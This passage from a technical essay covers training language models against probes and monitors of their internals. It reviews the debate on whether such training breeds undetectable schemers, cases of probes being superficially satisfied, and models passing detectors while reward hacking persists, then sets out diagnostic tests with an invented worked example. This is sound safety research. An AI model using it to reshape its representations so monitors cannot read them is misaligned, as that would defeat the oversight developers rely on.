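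The detection probes also worked on the trained model, where 85% of the claims they flagged were false and they caught 56% of all false claims. On the untrained model, also with repairs inserted, they caught about 8 of 13 false claims per answer, or 62%. The probes may have become slightly less sensitive, or the false claims that survived training may be harder to detect.

Goodfire concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations", at least in this setup. The experiment is a weak test of this claim, because the probes score a frozen copy's activations and the student gets no reward for changing its own representations. The main results include no run in which the probes scored the student's own activations, so they can't show how much the frozen copy contributed.

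Probe scores can also be poor rewards from the start. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used learned features of a robot-control model's activations as the reward. It reports that using this reward to choose among possible actions found actions that scored much higher, but the robot was no more successful at its tasks.

### The case for leaving internals alone

Goodfire's plans set off an argument in early 2026 about whether anyone should train on internals at all. The critics' position goes back to Zvi Mowshowitz, who named the practice in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on the method the model used to produce it or on the technique used to inspect that method.

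The first is that developers need a test of alignment that they have not used in training. They can't tell from good behavior alone whether a model has good aims or just expects to be watched, but they might be able to tell from its internals.

The second argument is that training against a detector makes the detector less reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", a sentence both sides still quote. Such training favors both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) applied this argument to Goodfire and predicts that any technique under such pressure will eventually degrade.

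*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* quantifies the worry with an example. A schemer is a model that only pretends to be aligned. Suppose a training run has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, a 40% chance of producing a schemer that the monitor would catch, and a 10% chance of producing one that it would miss. If training against the monitor only eliminates the detectable schemers, the chance of an aligned model rises to 83%, but the chance of an undetected schemer also rises, from 10% to 17%. The essay therefore concludes that, on these assumptions, one should almost never train against the monitor.

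A developer who uses the monitor only as a test, and discards the models it catches, faces the same odds among the models that pass. But in 40% of cases, this developer first learns that the training method produces schemers, and can change it. The conclusion also depends on training against the monitor having no wider benefit. If it turned a fraction c of the undetectable schemers into aligned models, the share of undetectable schemers afterwards would be 0.1·(1 − c)/0.6, which is below the original 10% whenever c is above 0.4. In general, training lowers this share only if c exceeds the share of models that the monitor would have caught.

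The third premise is that a developer who trains on activations has no better check to fall back on. A commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out that a developer who trains on behavior can still inspect the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If training on the activations makes the bad behavior disappear, the developer has no deeper level to inspect to see whether it is really gone.

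### Nanda's reply

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda disputes mainly the second premise and partly the first. All training optimizes some proxy for what people want, including the human ratings of answers that developers routinely train on. Nanda sees no fundamental reason why training on behavior should be acceptable and training on internals forbidden, and thinks whether to train on internals depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

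One can accept that probe scores are proxies like any other training signal and still object to training on them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on human ratings, because it also rewards bad behavior that looks good, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026). Most critics also agree that every training signal is a proxy, but insist only that one detector stay out of training.

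Nanda's second argument is the one about the path of least resistance: a penalty only has to be harder to get around than the good alternative is to learn. With a probe as reward, one can say fairly exactly what "harder" means. If each response had its own adjustable score, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities, the average push on a response would be

π(y)·(R(y) − average reward)

Training would then reinforce two responses with the same reward in proportion to how often the model already writes them. Suppose a model writes a good repair in 10% of its attempts and a bad one that the probe wrongly accepts in 0.01%. Training would reinforce the good repair 1,000 times as strongly. This is only a rough guide, because responses in a real network share parameters.

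By this measure, *Features as Rewards* was a favorable case. Before training, Gemma correctly retracted about 9% of its false claims and corrected about 7%, so roughly one attempt in six was good. The result is much weaker evidence about training a model out of something it does almost every time, where the good alternative may be as rare as the response that fools the probe. In some experiments, models satisfied a detector while the behavior persisted. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe examples in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, though better-designed interventions reduced the problem.

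Nanda disputes the first premise, arguing that interpretability has not yet proved good enough to be the final test. Nanda trusts no existing lie detector, and developers who report inspecting a model's internals before release don't yet base their decisions on the results. If the test doesn't work, developers lose little by training on it. But this weakens the case for training on internals, because a probe too unreliable for an audit may also be a poor reward.

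When one interpretability tool fails, others may still work. If linear probes fail, researchers may still be able to use nonlinear probes or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath of Goodfire concedes that naively passing a gradient through a probe tends to ruin the probe. He suggests using faster tools during training and reserving slower, more thorough ones for the audit. But he acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, so they might fail together.

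Critics doubt that any such division is safe while so much of a model remains unexplained. One reply to *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues that the selection pressure moves into the parts nobody understands. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* accepts training on internals if some measures uncorrelated with the training signal remain for validation. This rule is sensible, but the review acknowledges that the correlation is hard to measure. Two detectors might degrade together under training, or they might have shared blind spots from the start.

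### Probes that keep changing

Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit during training than about frozen ones. After training against a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one that works. Refitting the probe every hundred steps blocks each new direction as the model moves to it, and may eventually produce a model that no probe can read. Nanda adds that refitting would, unfortunately, probably make the training more effective.

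A commenter objected that if a model has moved its representation once and a linear probe could still find it, the model will most likely make the same kind of move again. Nanda replied that refitting the probe many times puts far more pressure on "the property of being probeable" than refitting it once.

The evidence so far suggests that training on probes harms monitoring less than feared. When Libon and colleagues refitted their probe after every step, training worked much better than with a frozen probe, as Nanda would expect, but new probes worked about as well on the trained models as on the original ones. Those runs were short, so they don't rule out damage from longer training. Fel and colleagues studied the same problem with reinforcement learning, taking the reward from a single fixed direction in the activations of a frozen copy of the model. At equal usefulness, their models were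 less harmful than those trained with the continually updated probes they tested, and harmfulness was also easier to monitor afterwards. If this result holds in other settings, developers may be able to train effectively with a probe and still monitor the model's activations.

People disagree about whether using probe scores as reward damages probes less than using them as a loss. Another commenter guessed that reward does more damage, because a gradient through one probe breaks only that probe, while the habits a model learns from reward might defeat many. Fel and colleagues' finding suggests the opposite, since the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through it.

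The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Nanda considers research in the area low-risk, partly because adding probes to a frontier developer's training system would be so difficult that nobody would do it without large gains. A commenter who disagreed estimated the work at a few days. Critics expect developers to adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it spoils the detectors. They think developers should first have to show that it doesn't. Commercial use was close in any case. In July 2026 Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training models, along with a reproduction of the hallucination work.

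### Byrnes's conditional defense

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks the critics are right about language models but not about learning systems in general. His counterexample in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) is human compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes argues that the brain's reward system must therefore respond to particular activity inside a learned model of the world, much as a probe does.

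In Byrnes's account, this doesn't ruin the signal because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change to predict events better, while desires, which Byrnes simplifies to a linear score on beliefs, change in response to reward. The detector reads the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward adjusts only the desires, so it doesn't change the beliefs the detector reads. In a language model, the same parameters store both, so a reward that discourages a thought can also change how the model represents it.

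A frozen copy also breaks the loop. Unlike the belief system in Byrnes's design, however, the copy does not keep learning, so a probe on it can detect only what the original model could represent.

Byrnes weakened the claim soon after publishing it. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans and the detector catches only one. No gradient would create the undetected plan, but if the system happened to try it, the reward would make it more common. A probe reward puts the same indirect pressure on a language model.

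One reader suggested that compassion survives only because an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that people's reward systems often stop responding to that picture even while it remains accurate. Another reader doubted that the brain has such a detector for anything as complicated as another person's state of mind. A third proposed building the separation into language models by letting rewards based on internals update only the parameters responsible for desires. It isn't clear that such parameters exist, or that a model designed to have them would be as capable as one without them.

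## How to tell which outcome a training run has produced

In the cases described so far, the value of the auxiliary loss was seldom enough to tell which outcome the training run had produced. A second measurement usually was, or would have been if it had been reported.

| Auxiliary loss | Most likely outcome | Evidence that settles it, or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LDIFS against emergent misalignment | Overridden | Missing: the distance that the loss penalizes |
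| Frozen toxicity probe in fine-tuning | Superficially satisfied | Missing: the value of the penalty |
| Frozen harmfulness probe | Superficially satisfied | Answers stayed harmful at a probe loss of zero |
| Contrastive loss between isolated blocks | Superficially satisfied, with a capability cost | The model predicted text worse |
| RMU and circuit breakers, as ways to remove knowledge | Superficially satisfied | Brief retraining restored the knowledge |
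| Penalty on 20 misalignment features | Success after one pass through the data, weaker after several | Misalignment returned in longer training |
| Harmfulness probe refitted at every step | Success, but fragile | Fine-tuning on harmless conversations undid it |
| REPA | Success | Better images than at λ = 0, even after millions of steps |
| Steerling's concept loss | Unclear | Missing: a test for leakage, and a full-size model without the concept module |

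In the superficial cases, the network could lower the auxiliary loss in an easier way than its designers intended, such as by lowering every probe score at once, encoding a token's position, or scrambling activations while the stored facts stayed in the weights. The losses that worked either prevented such shortcuts, as refitting the probe did, or supplied something useful for the task, as DINOv2's features did for image generation.

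The tests below are ordered from those every project needs to those needed only when the results are unclear. Nearly all of them depend on a comparison with a λ = 0 run, so that run comes first.

### 1. Sweep the weight, with several seeds

The range of weights should come from the gradient norm ratio r, because λ has no natural scale. One way is to measure r at λ = 1 on a checkpoint a few hundred steps into the λ = 0 run, then choose weights that put r between about 0.01 and 100. If r is 0.002 at λ = 1, the weights run from 5 to 50,000. Waiting a few hundred steps matters for a loss like LDIFS, whose gradient starts at zero. A sweep chosen this way would have shown whether the flat response to LDIFS came from weights that were too small.

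Each run is then a point on a plot of task score against the target property. A single combined score can hide the trade-off. Xin and colleagues ranked three specialized methods by a weighted average over two translation tasks. MGDA ranked first when French had 90% of the weight and last when the tasks were weighted equally.

Several seeds are necessary to recognize a capability cost. In the Faroese test by Kaczér and colleagues, the model scored 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.5% with LDIFS, which looks like a cost of two points. But both figures come from single runs. Five runs of ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the LDIFS run was only 1.2 points below average, or about 1.6 standard errors. With n runs per condition and a standard deviation of s between seeds, the standard error of the difference is

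s·√(2/n)

Five runs per condition would reduce it to about 0.45 points here, enough to detect a 1.5-point decline in performance fairly reliably.

This test requires the most compute. One run at each of five weights and one at λ = 0, plus four more seeds each for λ = 0 and the chosen weight, add up to 14 runs. Testing on a smaller model first can narrow the range of weights.

Repeating the sweep with different seeds doesn't guard against a badly tuned learning rate, which changed results far more than seeds did in Xin and colleagues' simulation. A flat response doesn't distinguish overriding from superficial satisfaction. The task score also has to be measured on data not used in training. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) found that networks trained on one task and networks trained on several often differed in test accuracy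 at the same training loss, and that the gap appeared within a few passes through the data. A normal training curve is therefore weak evidence that the auxiliary loss hasn't harmed the model.

### 2. Log the auxiliary loss and the gradient norm ratio

The λ = 0 run should record the auxiliary loss too, without training on it. Many losses fall by themselves as the network learns its task, so the relevant quantity is how much further the loss falls when it counts:

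share of the possible fall = (L₀ − L_λ)/(L₀ − L_min)

L₀ is the final auxiliary loss at λ = 0, L_λ is the final auxiliary loss at the weight being tested, and L_min is the lowest value the loss can take, often zero. A share below about a tenth suggests overriding, though the cutoff is arbitrary.

It also helps to calculate the loss a trivial solution would give. For example, a constant guess would match Steerling's reported concept loss. A lower loss doesn't prove success, because the network may have learned another shortcut, as happened in the contrastive experiment by Moon and colleagues.

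Logging the auxiliary loss adds almost no training time, but computing r requires a separate gradient for each loss. At the speeds Xin and colleagues measured, doing this at every step would more than double the training time, while doing it every hundredth step would add about 1.4%.

If r stays small for most of training and the auxiliary loss barely falls, the weight λ is too low, unless the probe scores nearly every example close to 1. Such a probe keeps r tiny even when λ is huge, and logging its average probability reveals the problem. Late in training, r is less informative because it approaches 1 at any λ.

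### 3. Compare the gradient cosine with a noise floor

A cosine of −0.05 between two losses could be mild conflict or strong conflict buried in noise. Comparing two batches of the same loss helps to tell them apart. Suppose each batch's gradient is the true gradient plus independent noise. Let s_task be the average cosine between the task gradients of two separate batches, and s_aux the same for the auxiliary loss. Without noise, both would be 1. With noise, the cosine between the two losses, measured on separate batches, is roughly

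measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(s_task·s_aux)

In the earlier example, the noise is three times as long as the true gradient, so s_task and s_aux are each 0.1, and a measured cosine of −0.05 means a true cosine of −0.5. If s_task or s_aux is indistinguishable from zero, the measured cosine can't be used to tell whether the gradients conflict, and the batches need to be larger. Averaging the cosine over many batches also helps. Mueller and colleagues used 200, which would reduce a standard deviation of 0.1 to a standard error of 0.007.

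Gradients can vary widely within a single task. On street scenes, Elich and colleagues found that the cosines between two tasks' gradients all fell within the range of cosines between different images' gradients for one task. On celebrity photographs, the reverse was mostly true.

Both losses should also use the same kind of data. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) studied molecular property prediction tasks. When two tasks shared fewer than 30% of their molecules, the gradient cosine no longer correlated significantly with how the tasks were related. Circuit breakers have this problem because one loss term uses harmful text and the other uses ordinary text, so a negative cosine between the terms could reflect the difference between the texts.

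Logging the cosine separately for each layer and stage of training adds little overhead to logging r. It can show where the two losses compete, but it predicts the outcome poorly. Mueller and colleagues trained image classifiers on a target task alongside different sets of other tasks. Lower cosines were associated with a more sharply curved loss surface but had almost no relation to test accuracy. When the target task was recognizing kinds of fish, the set with the lowest cosine gave the best accuracy. Royer and colleagues likewise found that the share of conflicting gradients did not correlate well with performance.

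Training on one task can also harm another when the cosine between them is near zero. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes a network that predicts the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys. Over five seeds, the cosines between its tasks averaged close to zero. But as the number of resistivity examples grew from 5,000 to 52,388, the share of variation in hardness that the network could predict fell from 0.87 to 0.67. The extra data probably gave resistivity a larger influence on the shared layers, which the cosine does not measure.

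### 4. Apply held-out, retrained and nonlinear probes

Probes show whether the activations still carry the property, and they cost little more than running the model on a few thousand labeled texts. Some precautions make the results easier to interpret:

- Have the trained model and the λ = 0 model read the same texts, so that new probes get enough examples even if one model rarely misbehaves.
- Record the average score of each class as well as the AUC, to catch a uniform shift.
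- Probe the later layers too, where the property may reappear.
- Treat an AUC far below 0.5 as a sign that the property is present with its direction reversed.

A nonlinear probe is useful when linear ones fail. It should face new examples, because a flexible probe can memorize its training set.

Probe accuracy is less useful for choosing where to attach the loss. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. A probe on the full activation was equally accurate at every layer, but shifting the activation along the direction under study had by far the clearest effect at layer 5. A probe that read only that direction narrowed the choice to roughly the first 16 layers but could not identify layer 5 among them.

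### 5. Test behavior, then intervene on the activations

A safety loss should be judged by how the trained model behaves. The test needs prompts and a grader that were not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint. Some of the prompts should resemble the training data, because the model may misbehave only on prompts like those. If about 30% of responses are bad, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Someone should also read the responses, since a model that writes broken text will score well on harmlessness. When the aim is to remove knowledge, the evaluation should also include relearning tests, which measure how easily further training restores that knowledge.

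If a model's behavior and the probe results conflict, the next step is to test whether the model uses the information that the probe reads, because a probe can only show that the information is decodable. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer found the right answer to 74% of the questions that a language model had answered wrongly, compared with 2% for guessing.

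Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property from the activations and watching what changes. They applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the task. For a single linear direction, the test goes as follows:

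1. Fit a new probe to the trained model and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Replace each activation h at that layer with h − (w·h)w, and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Measure how much the behavior changes.
4. Repeat with random directions, scaled so that they change the activation by the same amount.
5. Fit another probe to the edited activations, and check that the model still writes normally.

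*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites the requirement that such an intervention remove the whole property (completeness) and leave other information alone (selectivity). The new probe in step 5 checks for completeness, while the random directions and the check on the writing help detect general damage.

Their own experiment shows that the features a probe relies on can differ from those that drive a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a sparse autoencoder to split its layer 20 activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. The two top-16 lists had only two features in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% of the answers. Removing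 features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe changed 6% of the answers, but moved the probe's score almost five times as much. Removing random features changed 1% of the answers.

The gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. An effect on behavior also doesn't prove that a feature means what its label suggests. On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, but it didn't make the model more accurate or more honest.

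When removing a property has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the removal may come after the model has used the property or leave another copy in use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the direction that encoded this depth from the activations did no harm. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking attention to a random position. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine attention, they found that the depth signal helped to direct it.

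A low probe AUC also doesn't prove that a layer has stopped contributing to the behavior. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

These interventions take little computing time because they need no training, but designing good controls takes work. They matter most when behavior has improved and the property remains decodable. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether preference training removed toxic reasoning or only the toxic output. If the model needs to recognize toxicity to avoid it, removing the direction should make its responses worse. If adding the direction back restores the old behavior, the model has probably kept the ability to misbehave but stopped activating it.

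### 6. Switch the loss off midway

The last test splits a run at a checkpoint. One branch continues with the auxiliary loss, and the other sets λ to 0. Both use the same data order and learning rate. Comparing the branches shows whether the auxiliary loss is still needed and whether it is still reducing task performance.

In the one-parameter toy example, dropping the auxiliary loss returns θ to 10. The task improves and the property is lost, so the losses were still in conflict. In the two-activation example, both losses have already reached zero, and dropping the auxiliary loss changes nothing. This stability is equally consistent with real success and superficial satisfaction, so telling them apart also requires the behavioral tests.

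Each branch requires running part of the training again. The result depends on when the split happens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that dropping REPA late helped and dropping it early hurt, so two or three split points are better than one. Results from the first steps after a split can also be misleading, because Adam's running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps at its default setting. If the auxiliary gradient was large, the branch without it will take unusually short steps until the average falls.

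### Decision table

The table covers losses meant to reduce an unwanted property and compares each run with one trained at λ = 0. If a loss is meant to add a property, the retrained probes should improve instead.

| Auxiliary loss | Behavior | Retrained probes | Reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely lower, r far below 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Overridden: weight too small | Reweight, or set a limit on the loss |
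| Barely lower, r around 1 or above | Unchanged | Unchanged | Overridden: the task opposes the loss, or the layer can't meet it | Move the layer or loosen the target |
| Already low at λ = 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The loss adds nothing to the task | Drop the loss or change the target |
| Much lower | Unchanged | Unchanged | Superficially satisfied | Change the target |
| Much lower | Unchanged | Linear probes worse, nonlinear ones unchanged | Superficially satisfied: the property has a new encoding | Change the target |
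| Much lower | Improved | Unchanged | Ambiguous: success, or suppression that is easy to undo | Intervene on activations and retrain briefly |
| Much lower | Improved | Worse | Probably success | Retrain briefly to see whether it lasts |
| Barely lower | Improved | Any | Ambiguous: noise, or damage to the model | Run more seeds and read the responses |

A task score more than about two standard errors below the λ = 0 average indicates that the auxiliary loss also reduced capability, whichever of these interpretations applies.

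### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for customer support and penalizes a frozen probe for flattery at layer 16. It trains four seeds at each weight. **Every number in this example is invented.**

| λ | r, early in training | Auxiliary loss | Flattering replies | AUC, retrained probes | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 34% | 0.94 | 71.2 |
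| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 33% | 0.94 | 71.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 32% | 0.93 | 70.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 21% | 0.92 | 67.0 |

The standard deviation between seeds is 0.6 for the task score and 2 percentage points for flattery. With four seeds per condition, the standard errors of the differences are 0.42 and 1.4.

At λ = 0.1, the auxiliary loss falls by only 8% of the possible amount, r is small and nothing else changes, so the task has overridden it. At λ = 1, the loss falls by 90% of the possible amount, but flattery drops by only 1.4 standard errors and new probes work as well as before, so the model has satisfied the loss superficially. The probe's average scores fell equally for flattering and ordinary replies, which confirms this. The task score is only one standard error lower, so there is no sign of lost capability.

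At λ = 10, flattery falls by 13 points (about nine standard errors). The task score falls by 4.2 points (ten standard errors), so this run has clearly lost capability. The property is still decodable, so the improvement in behavior is ambiguous. The company therefore removes the new probe's direction from the activations. This lowers flattery from 34% to 22% in the λ = 0 model but only from 21% to 20% in the λ = 10 model, while removing random directions changes it by at most a point in either. The penalized model seems to rely much less on the probe's direction.

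The company then fine-tunes both models on 400 neutral conversations. Flattery returns to 31% in the penalized model and stays at 34% in the unpenalized one, so the penalty had mostly suppressed a behavior that the model could easily recover. The next run should go back to λ = 1 and refit the probe during training, since a higher weight on the frozen probe has already hurt task performance.

### Matching the remedy to the outcome

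Reweighting is the right response when r was small throughout. The 20-feature penalty against misalignment needed weights in the thousands before it had much effect. Setting a limit on the loss instead removes the need to search for a weight and can also reduce harm to capabilities. It can't fix superficial satisfaction, because the shortcut also meets the limit.

Moving the loss to another layer helps when the current layer is wrong for one of the objectives. REPA worked better at a lower layer, whereas the penalty on movement along a safety direction had to cover later layers as well. Probes above the penalized layer can help distinguish these cases. If the property reappears there, the loss should cover those layers too. If the task score has dropped and the property has not reappeared, a lower layer is worth trying.

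If the auxiliary loss has been satisfied only superficially, the target has to change to block the shortcut. Refitting the probe or comparing matched pairs of texts removes the benefit of a uniform shift in activations. The new target may have its own shortcut, so it needs the same tests as the old one.

Stopping the auxiliary loss early suits a loss meant to teach the network something the task can build on. It is riskier for a safety penalty, because the task may still favor the unwanted behavior once the penalty is gone. The branch without the auxiliary loss shows whether the behavior returns, if it runs long enough.

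Dropping the auxiliary loss makes sense when no loss weight in a wide sweep improves the property without unacceptable side effects, or when a simpler method does better. For example, mixing in harmless conversations worked far better than LDIFS against emergent misalignment, as measured on the standard questions.
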